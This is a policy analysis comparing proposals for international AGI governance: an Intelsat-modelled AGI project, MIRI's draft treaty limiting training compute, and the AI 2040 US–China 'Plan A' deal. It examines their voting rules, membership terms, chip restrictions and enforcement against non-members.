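The Montreal Protocol and the plans to certify countries regulate what each country does on its own territory. Countries can also build and own a technology together, as they did with communications satellites through Intelsat, founded in 1964. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, applies this model to AGI and sets out what non-members would have to do and what they would receive.

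### A small founding group on interim terms

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first man into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States wanted a quick victory in the space race and a network that reached developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The telephone company AT&T planned its own network, but it had little reason to serve anywhere besides the United States and Europe, since most telephone traffic ran between them. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations.

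Within a month the US government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared the Soviet Union would stall talks at the UN, and expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation. It negotiated with the Europeans instead, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance them. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The first governments signed in August 1964, two years after Congress had acted.

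The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists nineteen prospective members and their quotas, which set each member's share of both the costs and the votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The negotiators based these figures on estimates of international telephone traffic.

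Any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, was eligible to join Intelsat. But a committee of the larger members had to approve a newcomer's quota during the first six months, and set its financial terms after that. Both decisions were among fourteen kinds that required the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus another 12.5 points. The United States could block any of these decisions but needed partners to pass one. Britain and France together had enough votes, while Britain and Canada fell just short.

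If the committee had not agreed on some budgets, contracts and launches within sixty days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so with their support the United States could go ahead without any European votes.

Intelsat membership seems to have been fairly open in practice. Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen acceded in 1965, and the list of parties in UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II* (1964) includes Algeria, India, Indonesia and Iraq.

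### How the American share fell

Newcomers' quotas came out of the existing members' quotas in proportion, up to a combined limit of 17 percent. Even if newcomers took all of that, the United States would keep 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent, a majority. (Forethought's history puts the starting share at 60.1 percent, but that would have left the United States just under half, so the treaty's figure is probably the right one.)

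In exchange for these terms, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The 1964 agreement committed the parties to definitive arrangements that would be open to every ITU member and give all parties a chance to shape general policy. The parties aimed to have these in force by January 1970. But the interim terms had no expiry date, and according to Forethought, the American negotiators meant to prolong them as long as possible. The new agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and entered into force on 12 February 1973, according to the copy published by Malta's foreign ministry (Intelsat, 1971).

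| | Interim terms (1964) | Definitive terms (in force 1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 percent at first, with a floor of 50.6 | At most 40 percent on the board |
| American power to block | Any decision, alone | Decisions of substance, with three allies |
| Countries with little traffic | A committee seat only for groups with 1.5 percent between them | One vote each in an assembly, and board seats for some regional groups |
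| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a review |

Each member's investment was now based on its actual use of the satellites. Votes on the board were based on the part of that investment that came from international traffic and certain domestic links. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) also bars any governor from casting more than 40 percent of the votes and divides the excess equally among the other governors. A heavy user's share of the votes could therefore be smaller than the share of the system it paid for.

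The United States also lost its veto. Four governors who held two-thirds of the votes could pass a substantive decision, and the United States could block this route alone if it held its full 40 percent. But a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors agreed, however few votes they held, so on a board of about twenty, seventeen smaller members could overrule the United States.

Washington accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator and suited poorer countries because they needed cheaper ground stations. Everyone also expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen the other members' position by the time of the renegotiation. In the commitment problem described earlier, the state that makes the promise becomes stronger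 before it has to keep it. With Intelsat the opposite was true, which may be the main reason the promise worked. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade over AGI if its dominance were growing.

### Intersputnik, the Soviet alternative

The Soviet Union belonged to the ITU and could have applied to join Intelsat. It had little reason to, since most of its long-distance communications were domestic, and Intelsat's voting rules mainly rewarded international traffic. In 1968 it proposed a separate organisation, Intersputnik, whose agreement came into force in 1972.

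Intersputnik's terms were more equal than Intelsat's. The preamble to the original *Agreement on the Establishment of the "Intersputnik" International System and Organization* (East Germany's Gesetzblatt, 1972) bases cooperation on respect for the sovereignty and independence of states. The 1996 amended version, published by Intersputnik, gives every member one vote and lets any government join by declaring that it shares the organisation's goals and accepts its obligations. The Soviet Union also provided free satellite channels until the end of 1973.

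Even so, Intersputnik remained tiny next to Intelsat, which had reached every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Most countries apparently valued a working network more than an equal vote. They could also use Intelsat without joining it. The agreement, reproduced in full as Intelsat (1971), let the board grant access to telecommunications companies outside the member states, and all applicants for a given type of service, members or not, paid the same rate. Outsiders had no vote and earned no return on investment.

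American control of launchers helped Intelsat too. In 1965 the United States banned launches of rival communications satellites from its territory, and Western Europe had no rocket that could put such satellites into high orbit until Ariane in 1979. The ban did not last, and France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974. Regional systems were competing with Intelsat in the 1980s.

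Intersputnik is only weak evidence about how excluded states behave, because the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat by choice and lost little by doing so. Intersputnik also did Intelsat's members no harm, since two satellite networks can operate side by side, but a second AGI project would restart the race that the first was meant to end.

Governments fully privatised Intelsat in 2001. They kept a body to supervise the company, and any UN or ITU member may join that body, according to the Irish Treaty Series (2009).

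### Four classes of country

The proposed AGI project would pool members' money, contract one or more companies to do the work, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its aims include holding a temporary monopoly, so that developers could slow down at dangerous points without a rival overtaking them, and preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence. It would also try to make sure non-members benefit, so they have less reason to steal models, race or neglect safety.

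| Class | Who belongs | Conditions | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Invest; train nothing above 10^27 FLOP without approval and oversight | Votes, profits, frontier chips, joint control of data centres |
| Later members | Any other country or economic area that buys equity; companies, without votes | The same limits for countries | Profits, and for countries votes and frontier chips |
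| Non-members in good standing | Countries that keep the main limits | No unapproved training above 10^27 FLOP; no aggression against members | A share of profits, model access, AI trade, a promise to respect sovereignty |
| Non-members under penalty | All other countries | – | No AI-related trade |

The first five founders already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are essential to the supply of chips. Forethought recommends that America's allies form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans did in the 1960s. The coalition could then threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project.

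William MacAskill, who wrote the proposal, supports it only tentatively. In a footnote to the version that Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will produce safe systems, and that any sudden acceleration from AI improving its own software will be fairly muted. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

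### What good standing requires and brings

The draft treaty sets two conditions for a non-member. It must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, and it must not have made cyberattacks or taken "other aggressive action" against members. The limit is fifty times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, so a country in good standing could keep a substantial AI industry. It would receive:

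- a fraction of the project's profits;
- the right to pay for access to models that the project has opened to outside users, and to trade in new products developed by AI;
- a commitment that members will not use AI, or capabilities gained from it, to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people on its soil;
- a commitment to a fair share of newly valuable resources.

A tenth of the equity would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, China would hold roughly 0.9 percent of the equity (0.03 from the equal half and 0.85 from the population half). It would get about 90 cents of every $100 in profit without having invested anything. The United States would get $52, but would have paid 52 percent of the investment.

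The loss of trade mainly penalizes conduct, because a country can avoid it without joining by observing the limits. But the draft treaty reserves frontier chips, defined as Nvidia's H100 (announced in 2022) or better, for members. A non-member that followed every rule would still be unable to buy these chips, so in this respect the project would penalize non-membership.

The sovereignty promise goes further than the NPT, which contains no security assurance. The promise covers only AI and what AI makes possible, so like the nuclear assurances it leaves out conventional attack. It is also unclear whom it protects, because its wording covers "any country's national sovereignty" but it appears in the list of benefits that countries under penalty do not receive. If members may use AI against those countries, then deciding who is in good standing also decides whom members may attack. An outsider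 would still have to decide whether to trust the promise once the project had succeeded, which is the commitment problem again.

The ban on aggression could disqualify almost any large country if the project applied it strictly, because many governments break into one another's networks to spy. The draft sets no time limit for past attacks and makes no exception for retaliation. It also has no penalty for a member that attacks an outsider.

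Outsiders would also stop at a fixed limit while the project trained ever larger systems. Forethought accepts that the project would bring AGI sooner, but considers this worthwhile for more control at the critical stage. A non-member that feared the members' growing lead would weigh this trade-off differently.

### Counting the votes

Voting power is proportional to equity. The United States holds 52 percent, the other eight founders together hold 15 percent, countries in good standing hold 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent is for sale in stages to later members. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include choosing the developer, setting the principles that govern the AI's behaviour, releasing models and amending the treaty.

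If all equity holders vote, the nine founders have 67 percent of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than they need to take a major decision without anyone else's consent. They can do so only if they all agree. The other eight founders average about 1.9 percent each, so if one of that size dissented, the rest would need support from later members or countries in good standing.

That margin widens if companies invest, because their shares carry no votes. If companies buy 10 of the 23 points, the voting equity shrinks to 90 points, of which the founders hold 67, or 74.4 percent. The table shows this case and some more extreme ones.

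| Equity that does not vote | Points that vote | United States | All founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| 10 points held by companies | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| 23 points held by companies | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| The same 23, plus the 10 for countries in good standing | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the third row, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes. It reaches two-thirds once companies have bought 22 of the 23 points. It would also have two-thirds on the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23, if unsold shares carry no votes.

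The last row is possible because the draft doesn't make clear whether the tenth of shares reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. It ties votes to equity, which those countries would hold, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If their shares don't vote, the United States can take major decisions alone once companies buy only 12 points.

The main text of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so the United States would always need at least five partners. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this rule out. If governments adopted the draft as it stands, the constraint on the United States would depend on who bought the shares.

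Voting rules also matter only while the strongest member obeys them. The main text proposes placing half the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut the data centres down. It also proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought suspects that the United States would reject the shared switches, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. These measures would protect the founders from the United States, but later members and outsiders would have none of these controls and would have to rely on the founders to keep restraining one another.

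### How open is the door?

The draft invites every country to join. A country that offers the investment and accepts the rules gets in unless two-thirds of the votes are against it, whereas a single member can keep an applicant out of the Australia Group or the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If all the equity is voted, the founders could refuse an applicant only if they were unanimous or had help from others. Under the main text's extra rule, any four founders could block a refusal. The United States could do so alone under either version, as long as it holds more than a third of the votes.

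This makes admission almost open to an applicant with one close ally among the founders, but much less so to one that the founders collectively distrust. The other countries together hold 33 percent, slightly less than they would need to stop the founders. The draft gives no grounds for refusing a willing applicant, so a united group could refuse one for any reason.

Members could also keep a country out without a vote on its admission. An applicant has to buy equity, and neither the price of the shares nor the timing of their sale is on the list of major decisions. A simple majority, which the United States holds, could presumably settle both. By contrast, Intelsat's committee needed a supermajority to set a newcomer's financial terms.

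Deciding whether a non-member is in good standing is also a major decision, but the treaty sets no default status. For a rival that had kept every limit, this might matter more than anything else in the treaty. If putting a country under penalty takes a two-thirds vote, one dissenting founder might be enough to protect it, but if recognising its good standing takes two-thirds, the United States alone can keep it under penalty.

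The compute threshold has a similar gap. The draft lets the project change the threshold as algorithms improve but does not list this as a major decision, so a simple majority could lower the limit below what an outsider was already doing. Judging that country's standing would still take a supermajority. Members could close these gaps by treating threshold changes and share sales as major decisions, and by presuming that a country is in good standing until an independent body finds otherwise.

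Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft is an interim arrangement. Definitive terms are to follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's smaller members expected to gain bargaining power before their terms were renegotiated, but the AGI project's renegotiation could come up to five years after it had reached its goal, when the founders might need nothing more from anyone else. Renegotiating earlier, such as before each large increase in training compute, would give later members and outsiders more influence.

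### China and Taiwan

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but it encourages China to join later. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent, it could not block a decision on which the founders agreed. China would also have to submit its own large training runs to a project whose data centres are all in the founders' territory. In return, it would get votes, profits in proportion to its investment, and the right to buy frontier chips.

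The chips are probably the strongest inducement and the riskiest one for the founders. The draft has no rule on withdrawal, so it is unclear what would happen if China bought large numbers of chips as a member and then left. O'Keefe's worry about benefits that a defector can keep applies here.

China might prefer to stay outside in good standing, with 0.9 percent of the equity and no seat. But the proposal names China and Russia as countries that might not be in good standing, and it presents other suppliers' agreement not to sell to such countries as an advantage for the United States. Officials in Beijing who read both passages could reasonably wonder whether the invitation was serious.

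The proposal includes some founders for their importance to the chip supply but excludes Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. The stated reason is to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the WTO, and Forethought suggests that it might get equity at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories.

Cheaper shares would not give Taiwan a kill switch or a founder's vote. The sovereignty promise might not help either, because it protects countries and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one. Taiwan would supply the project's most important component while depending on the founders to defend it.

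Intelsat handled the same dispute in the opposite way. The government in Taiwan signed the 1964 agreement as the Republic of China because it, not Beijing, then held China's seat in the ITU. Basing eligibility on membership of another organisation carries over that organisation's exclusions, even though the rule looks neutral.

### Does wider membership spread the technology?

A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it might be hard or impossible for a multinational project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this problem alone could make such a project undesirable. The 2026 proposal partly supports this objection, listing weaker information security, due to the larger number of participants, as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project.

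The reply in the same discussion was that some spread may be good because it keeps power from concentrating. The project could limit unwanted spread by keeping membership small, requiring strict security from its contractors and member governments, and sharing only some kinds of information. Member countries would also have less reason to build their own frontier systems or publish them.

Intelsat's rules support the idea of selective sharing. Its members could use, without royalties, the inventions and data that came directly out of its contracts. But the text in the UK Treaty Series excludes from this right anything to do with launchers, which could also carry nuclear warheads.

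That line would be harder to draw for AI. A satellite and its rocket are separate machines, whereas one set of model weights may be able to design both medicines and weapons. Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders protects them in storage, but to run the model, the project would have to reassemble them in data centres in several countries. Researchers would also learn methods they could take to another employer or government.

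For later members, though, the objection may concern the wrong part of the design. They would receive profits and votes, but no weights or technical files, so admitting another member need not reveal much. It would, however, let another country buy frontier chips. The project could grant votes and profits on joining and release chips gradually, in quantities that inspectors could track.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a model based on investment instead of membership, in which investors around the world could buy into an AGI developer that operates under a government's rules. It argues that this is more inclusive and practical than a project modelled on Intelsat. Selling shares does not require giving the buyer any technology, so this model could widen ownership with less risk of spreading it. But an outsider that feared attack or dependence would still need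 an assurance from the government that made the rules, which a shareholding would not provide.

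## Draft superintelligence treaties led by the United States and China

Two designs would be led by the United States and China, unlike the Intelsat-style AGI project, which would leave China out of its founding group. In both, every other country, including America's allies, would join later or stay outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a scenario in which the two governments agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence by ten years.

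Both plans must account for countries outside the core. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### A council of two

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be housed in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

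Article III gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Both must agree on every new decision, and each can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules. The Council may invite other parties to join its debates without a vote. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that the agreement can change quickly, but they expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI might later join it.

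The other parties accept the same limits on training but have far less control over enforcement. Under Article IV(2)(b), a Japanese company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be physically present, and either could refuse. The same rule lets China block American companies and the United States block Chinese ones, but Japan can't block companies from either country.

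Article X(3) allows any party to request an urgent inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council has to approve it by consensus. The draft doesn't require a Council member to stand aside in its own case, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American data centre. Article III(5) does give ordinary parties one financial advantage by having the Council members pay the regular budget.

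None of the fifteen articles sets out how a state joins. Scher and colleagues want as many members as possible, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post about non-parties, urges the founders to "keep the door open". But under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accede to a treaty that has no accession clause only if the states concerned agree, so an applicant on bad terms with Washington or Beijing could not count on admission. An accession article with published conditions would put the stated intention of open membership into practice.

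The agreement needs Taiwan's chip factories, but China would not accept Taiwan as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does with nuclear safeguards. This would make Taiwan an outsider in good standing, a status the draft gives to no one else.

### Chips for members only

Several articles apply directly to states that have not joined.

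| Article | Effect on a non-party |
|---|---|
| I | Only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised |
| II(2)(a) | Unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence |
| VI(4)(c) | Parties presume against selling it AI chips or the equipment to make them |
| VI(5) | Parties need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips |
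| VIII(4) | Parties may not fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research |
| X(1)(b) | Parties may cooperate to detect dangerous AI activity on its territory |
| XII | Any party may act against a prohibited project there, if necessary by force |
| XV(4) | A state that has withdrawn remains exposed to the same action |

Article VI penalises non-members even if they stay below every training limit, whereas the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with non-parties that complied. The penalty also extends well beyond AI, because the draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. That process dates from around 2011, and such chips are common in cars and household electronics.

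Parties can buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also offer access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, as well as technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for making chips. They could still rent remote access to monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban this too.

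The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly. Sales need the Council's consensus even between parties (Article VI(4)(b)), because a country might join, build a chip industry and leave. Article XV also requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This addresses O'Keefe's worry about benefits that a defector could keep, but it makes those benefits worth less to a state deciding whether to join, because the state could use the chips it bought only while it remained a party.

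The ban would have to be very tight. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a thousand would take twelve days, and 100,000 would take less than three hours. They think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of chips joins. It expects the stocks of countries that stay out to shrink as chips break or become obsolete.

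Better algorithms could offset some of the coalition's advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If outsiders kept up that pace for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in three days. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That seems plausible, since researchers need chips to test new methods.

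An outsider could also weaken the agreement without coming close to superintelligence. Members might secretly move research there, and a few leading researchers could emigrate with scarce expertise. Companies bound by the agreement would complain to their governments about cheaper foreign competitors. Each additional outsider makes monitoring more expensive, which discourages small countries from joining early.

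### Force against a state that never signed

Under Article XII, a party may take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that anyone, "whether a Party or a non-Party", is building or about to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies.

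The threshold for action is below superintelligence itself. Under Article II(2)(a), an outsider that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose.

A party may strike without the Council's prior approval. It must keep its action necessary and proportionate, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and end the action once the threat is gone. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime. Other parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. The Council reviews each case afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Under Article XI, any party may complain that another has misused these powers, but non-parties, the most likely targets of a Protective Action, may not.

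The earlier worked example roughly shows how the chip ban and the threat of force would combine. With only a penalty for non-membership, the outsider held back if q, the chance that members keep their promises, was above 0.89. If members would also find and destroy four out of five prohibited projects, racing is worth 0.016 instead of 0.08, and the outsider holds back if q is above 0.18. It needs much less trust, but restraint is worth at most 0.09, compared with 0.54 in the starting case. Being that much worse off would give it good reason to look for chips elsewhere.

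That calculation assumes the outsider is safe as long as it shows restraint. Article XII implies this by allowing action only against prohibited projects, but no article guarantees it. Members would give up little by offering a negative security assurance to states that keep to the limits. One of the paper's appendices contains a possible model that has no equivalent in the draft treaty. In a hypothetical first stage, the United States and China declare that they will not be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

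Barnett and Scher, who helped write the draft, had earlier doubted that mutual sabotage could keep the peace for long. They now describe deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The two positions are compatible for members, because inspectors could identify a violation and monitored data centres would be easy to find. But outsiders admit no inspectors, so the risk of misjudging their intentions remains.

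### Can signatories regulate non-signatories?

A treaty normally binds only states that have consented to it, but Article XII refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" articles they never accepted. One reader of the draft found this politically far-fetched. He expected governments that weren't worried about superintelligence to see it as a power grab or a blatant breach of the international order, and he doubted that a superpower would hand over authority it could never recover.

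One author replied that they were imagining a world in which at least some leaders were already very concerned. Refusing to sign would then be unattractive, because a country that joined would have access to chips for running existing models, while one that stayed out would have few chips and risk members disrupting its projects. The author added that this had more to do with the general situation than with the draft's text, and claimed no special expertise on the withdrawal terms.

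Article XII(1) of the draft justifies pre-emptive action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may require it. However, Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how far that wording allows a state to strike first. The members agree not to call such a strike aggression, but their agreement would not bind the target or its allies.

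Scher and colleagues also cite precedents, including the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, and the June 2025 airstrikes on Iran. They say these precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures work. North Korea, for example, left the NPT and kept its weapons despite sanctions.

This reply is convincing for an outsider that is weak and depends on trade with both powers, but much less convincing for Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. According to the draft's own commentary, the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states will join only if membership serves their security and economic interests. In practice the founders would have to negotiate with those states, and the rules for outsiders would apply mainly to countries that could not resist. The reply also assumes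 that fear of superintelligence is widely shared. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see foreign powers threatening to bomb its data centres over a technology those powers had already developed for themselves.

### How Plan A would widen

In *AI 2040*, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls its main course Plan A because it is a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project stresses that it is not a prediction. AI continues to improve under the deal, mostly through additional chips, while governments try to hold back advances in algorithms.

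According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan for a podcast, the agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually expand to every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. This would include the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and any country whose laboratories were approaching the frontier. Countries with neither would have little to bargain with and no obvious way to join.

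Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and all of them could verify what the others were doing. One attraction is that no government would have to accept orders from an international agency that a rival might come to dominate. A country that joined late would also see the evidence for itself, whereas MIRI's draft guarantees the complete inspection record only to the United States and China. But a lax national regulator could put everyone at risk, and the other members could do little except complain or leave.

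Mutual checking depends on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The two countries would then move these chips to licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. A covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

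Letting members continue to improve their AI has an advantage over a long halt, because an outsider with 100,000 hidden chips then falls further behind. If members stop at a fixed level, the same outsider gets closer every year and may eventually pass them.

Plan A is less developed on who makes decisions. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make all computing visible to governments but has no decision procedures. A country hoping to join therefore can't tell what the terms of entry would be, what vote it would have or whether it could appeal. MIRI's draft at least makes clear that applicants would have little say.

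### Letting others catch up

Plan A would allow several companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project could build an overwhelming lead. This addresses the commitment problem more directly than most promises in other proposals, because a country that has caught up can respond if another breaks its word.

Openness about research serves the same purpose. The plan would require developers to publish their ideas, although data centres serving customers would remain private. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the deal as a form of arms control that would give both powers time to become confident that their systems are safe, without fearing that the other was neglecting safety. Other countries could read the same research and judge the danger for themselves.

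Publication could also help someone build a dangerous system outside the agreement. A critic in the AI Futures Project's online discussion feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict such knowledge to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. But he accepted that other governments would invest more in their own research if Washington simply kept the research from foreigners.

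Another participant pointed out that his version might not be stable either. If only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter limits if governments had the will for them, but worried that the limits would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

Plan A has a safeguard in case the deal breaks down. Each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began, using kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries. In one version, the United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could disable the other's machines without bombing the other's territory. The host countries would gain investment and some influence over both powers. They would also have to agree to let a great power destroy buildings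 on their soil, and would presumably want evacuation rules, compensation and a promise that only the data centres would be attacked.

### The dilemma between Washington and Beijing

The United States has the most to lose from letting others catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues list losing that lead among the drawbacks of their own draft. Forethought published a critique arguing, among other objections, that Plan A would empower China. One reader welcomed this argument and asked how the two governments could reach a deal that preserved the current balance of power.

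But China might not accept a deal that preserved the balance, because it would have to open its data centres to American auditors and remain in second place. It could reasonably regard this as containment, much like the existing export controls, except that China would be helping to enforce it. Other countries close to the frontier would face the same choice, but would have to accept a larger gap.

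The plan's main reassurance to the United States is that China's gains would be reversible. If China used the deal to catch up and then broke it, the United States could destroy the chips China had added. But this works only for hardware, because Chinese engineers would keep the methods they had learned, and a model's weights might survive on a hidden server. Forethought's readers also asked whether the agreement should slow chip production, and how quickly a country that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage. The safeguard would fail if gaining that advantage took less time than destroying the chips.

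A compromise may be possible between a deal that makes the two countries equal and one that freezes the current gap. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a small concession was enough to persuade a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race to join. For example, the deal could let China close most of the gap over several years while the United States kept a modest advantage in computing power. The model can't show whether such a deal would be politically acceptable within either country.

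The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that agreement is likely. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They put the odds that the deal, once adopted, would break down or suffer serious damage in its first ten years at about 48 percent. Together, the two estimates imply a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the deal and it remains in good order for a decade. According to Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

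Friedman credits the authors with honesty but argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. Their answer is that Plan A is plausible enough to aim for. They also include an alternative, Plan S, which would halt development for much longer, and one of them said that it "might even be better than Plan A".

The estimate of collapse matters more to an outsider than the estimate of adoption, because the outsider will face the choice only if the deal exists. If a benefit is due in the tenth year and depends on the deal being intact, the chance of receiving it is at most 52 percent by the paper's own estimate, below the 59 percent that the outsider needed in the starting case of the worked example. Benefits that arrive in the first few years would be much more credible.

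### When the limits are lifted

Both plans are meant to end with the development of safe superintelligence, and an outsider that has held back needs to know what happens then. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting MIRI's restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what people intend), a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project. These conditions appear in the paper's main text but not in the treaty. Under Articles XIV and XV, the agreement lasts indefinitely, and the Council can amend it without the consent of other parties or outsiders.

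Two of these conditions could leave outsiders worse off than members. If strong controls on proliferation must be in place before training resumes, the chip ban may continue after members have lifted their own limits. Finke assumes that if training resumes inside a joint project, everyone outside it would remain restricted.

Finke examined the termination rules of earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends that an AI agreement run for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

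An outsider would give up less under a fixed term than under an indefinite halt, but a fixed term also lets everyone prepare for its end. Finke warns that developers might spend the last years getting ready to expand. Members that had kept buying chips for permitted uses would be much better placed to do this. Suppose an outsider starts with 5 percent of the world's AI chips. If the members' stock grows by half each year for five years, and the outsider's stock falls by half in total over that time, the outsider ends up with about 0.35 percent. MIRI's draft lets the Council cap chip production, which would slow this shift but not stop it.

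Finke also recommends a right to withdraw on four months' notice, based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. He imagines a non-signatory that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips to train at the agreed limit and is starting to build. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. Under MIRI's twelve-month notice, the outsider could finish the data centre eight months before any member could withdraw, so MIRI's draft would have to rely on the chip ban or Article XII to deal with it.

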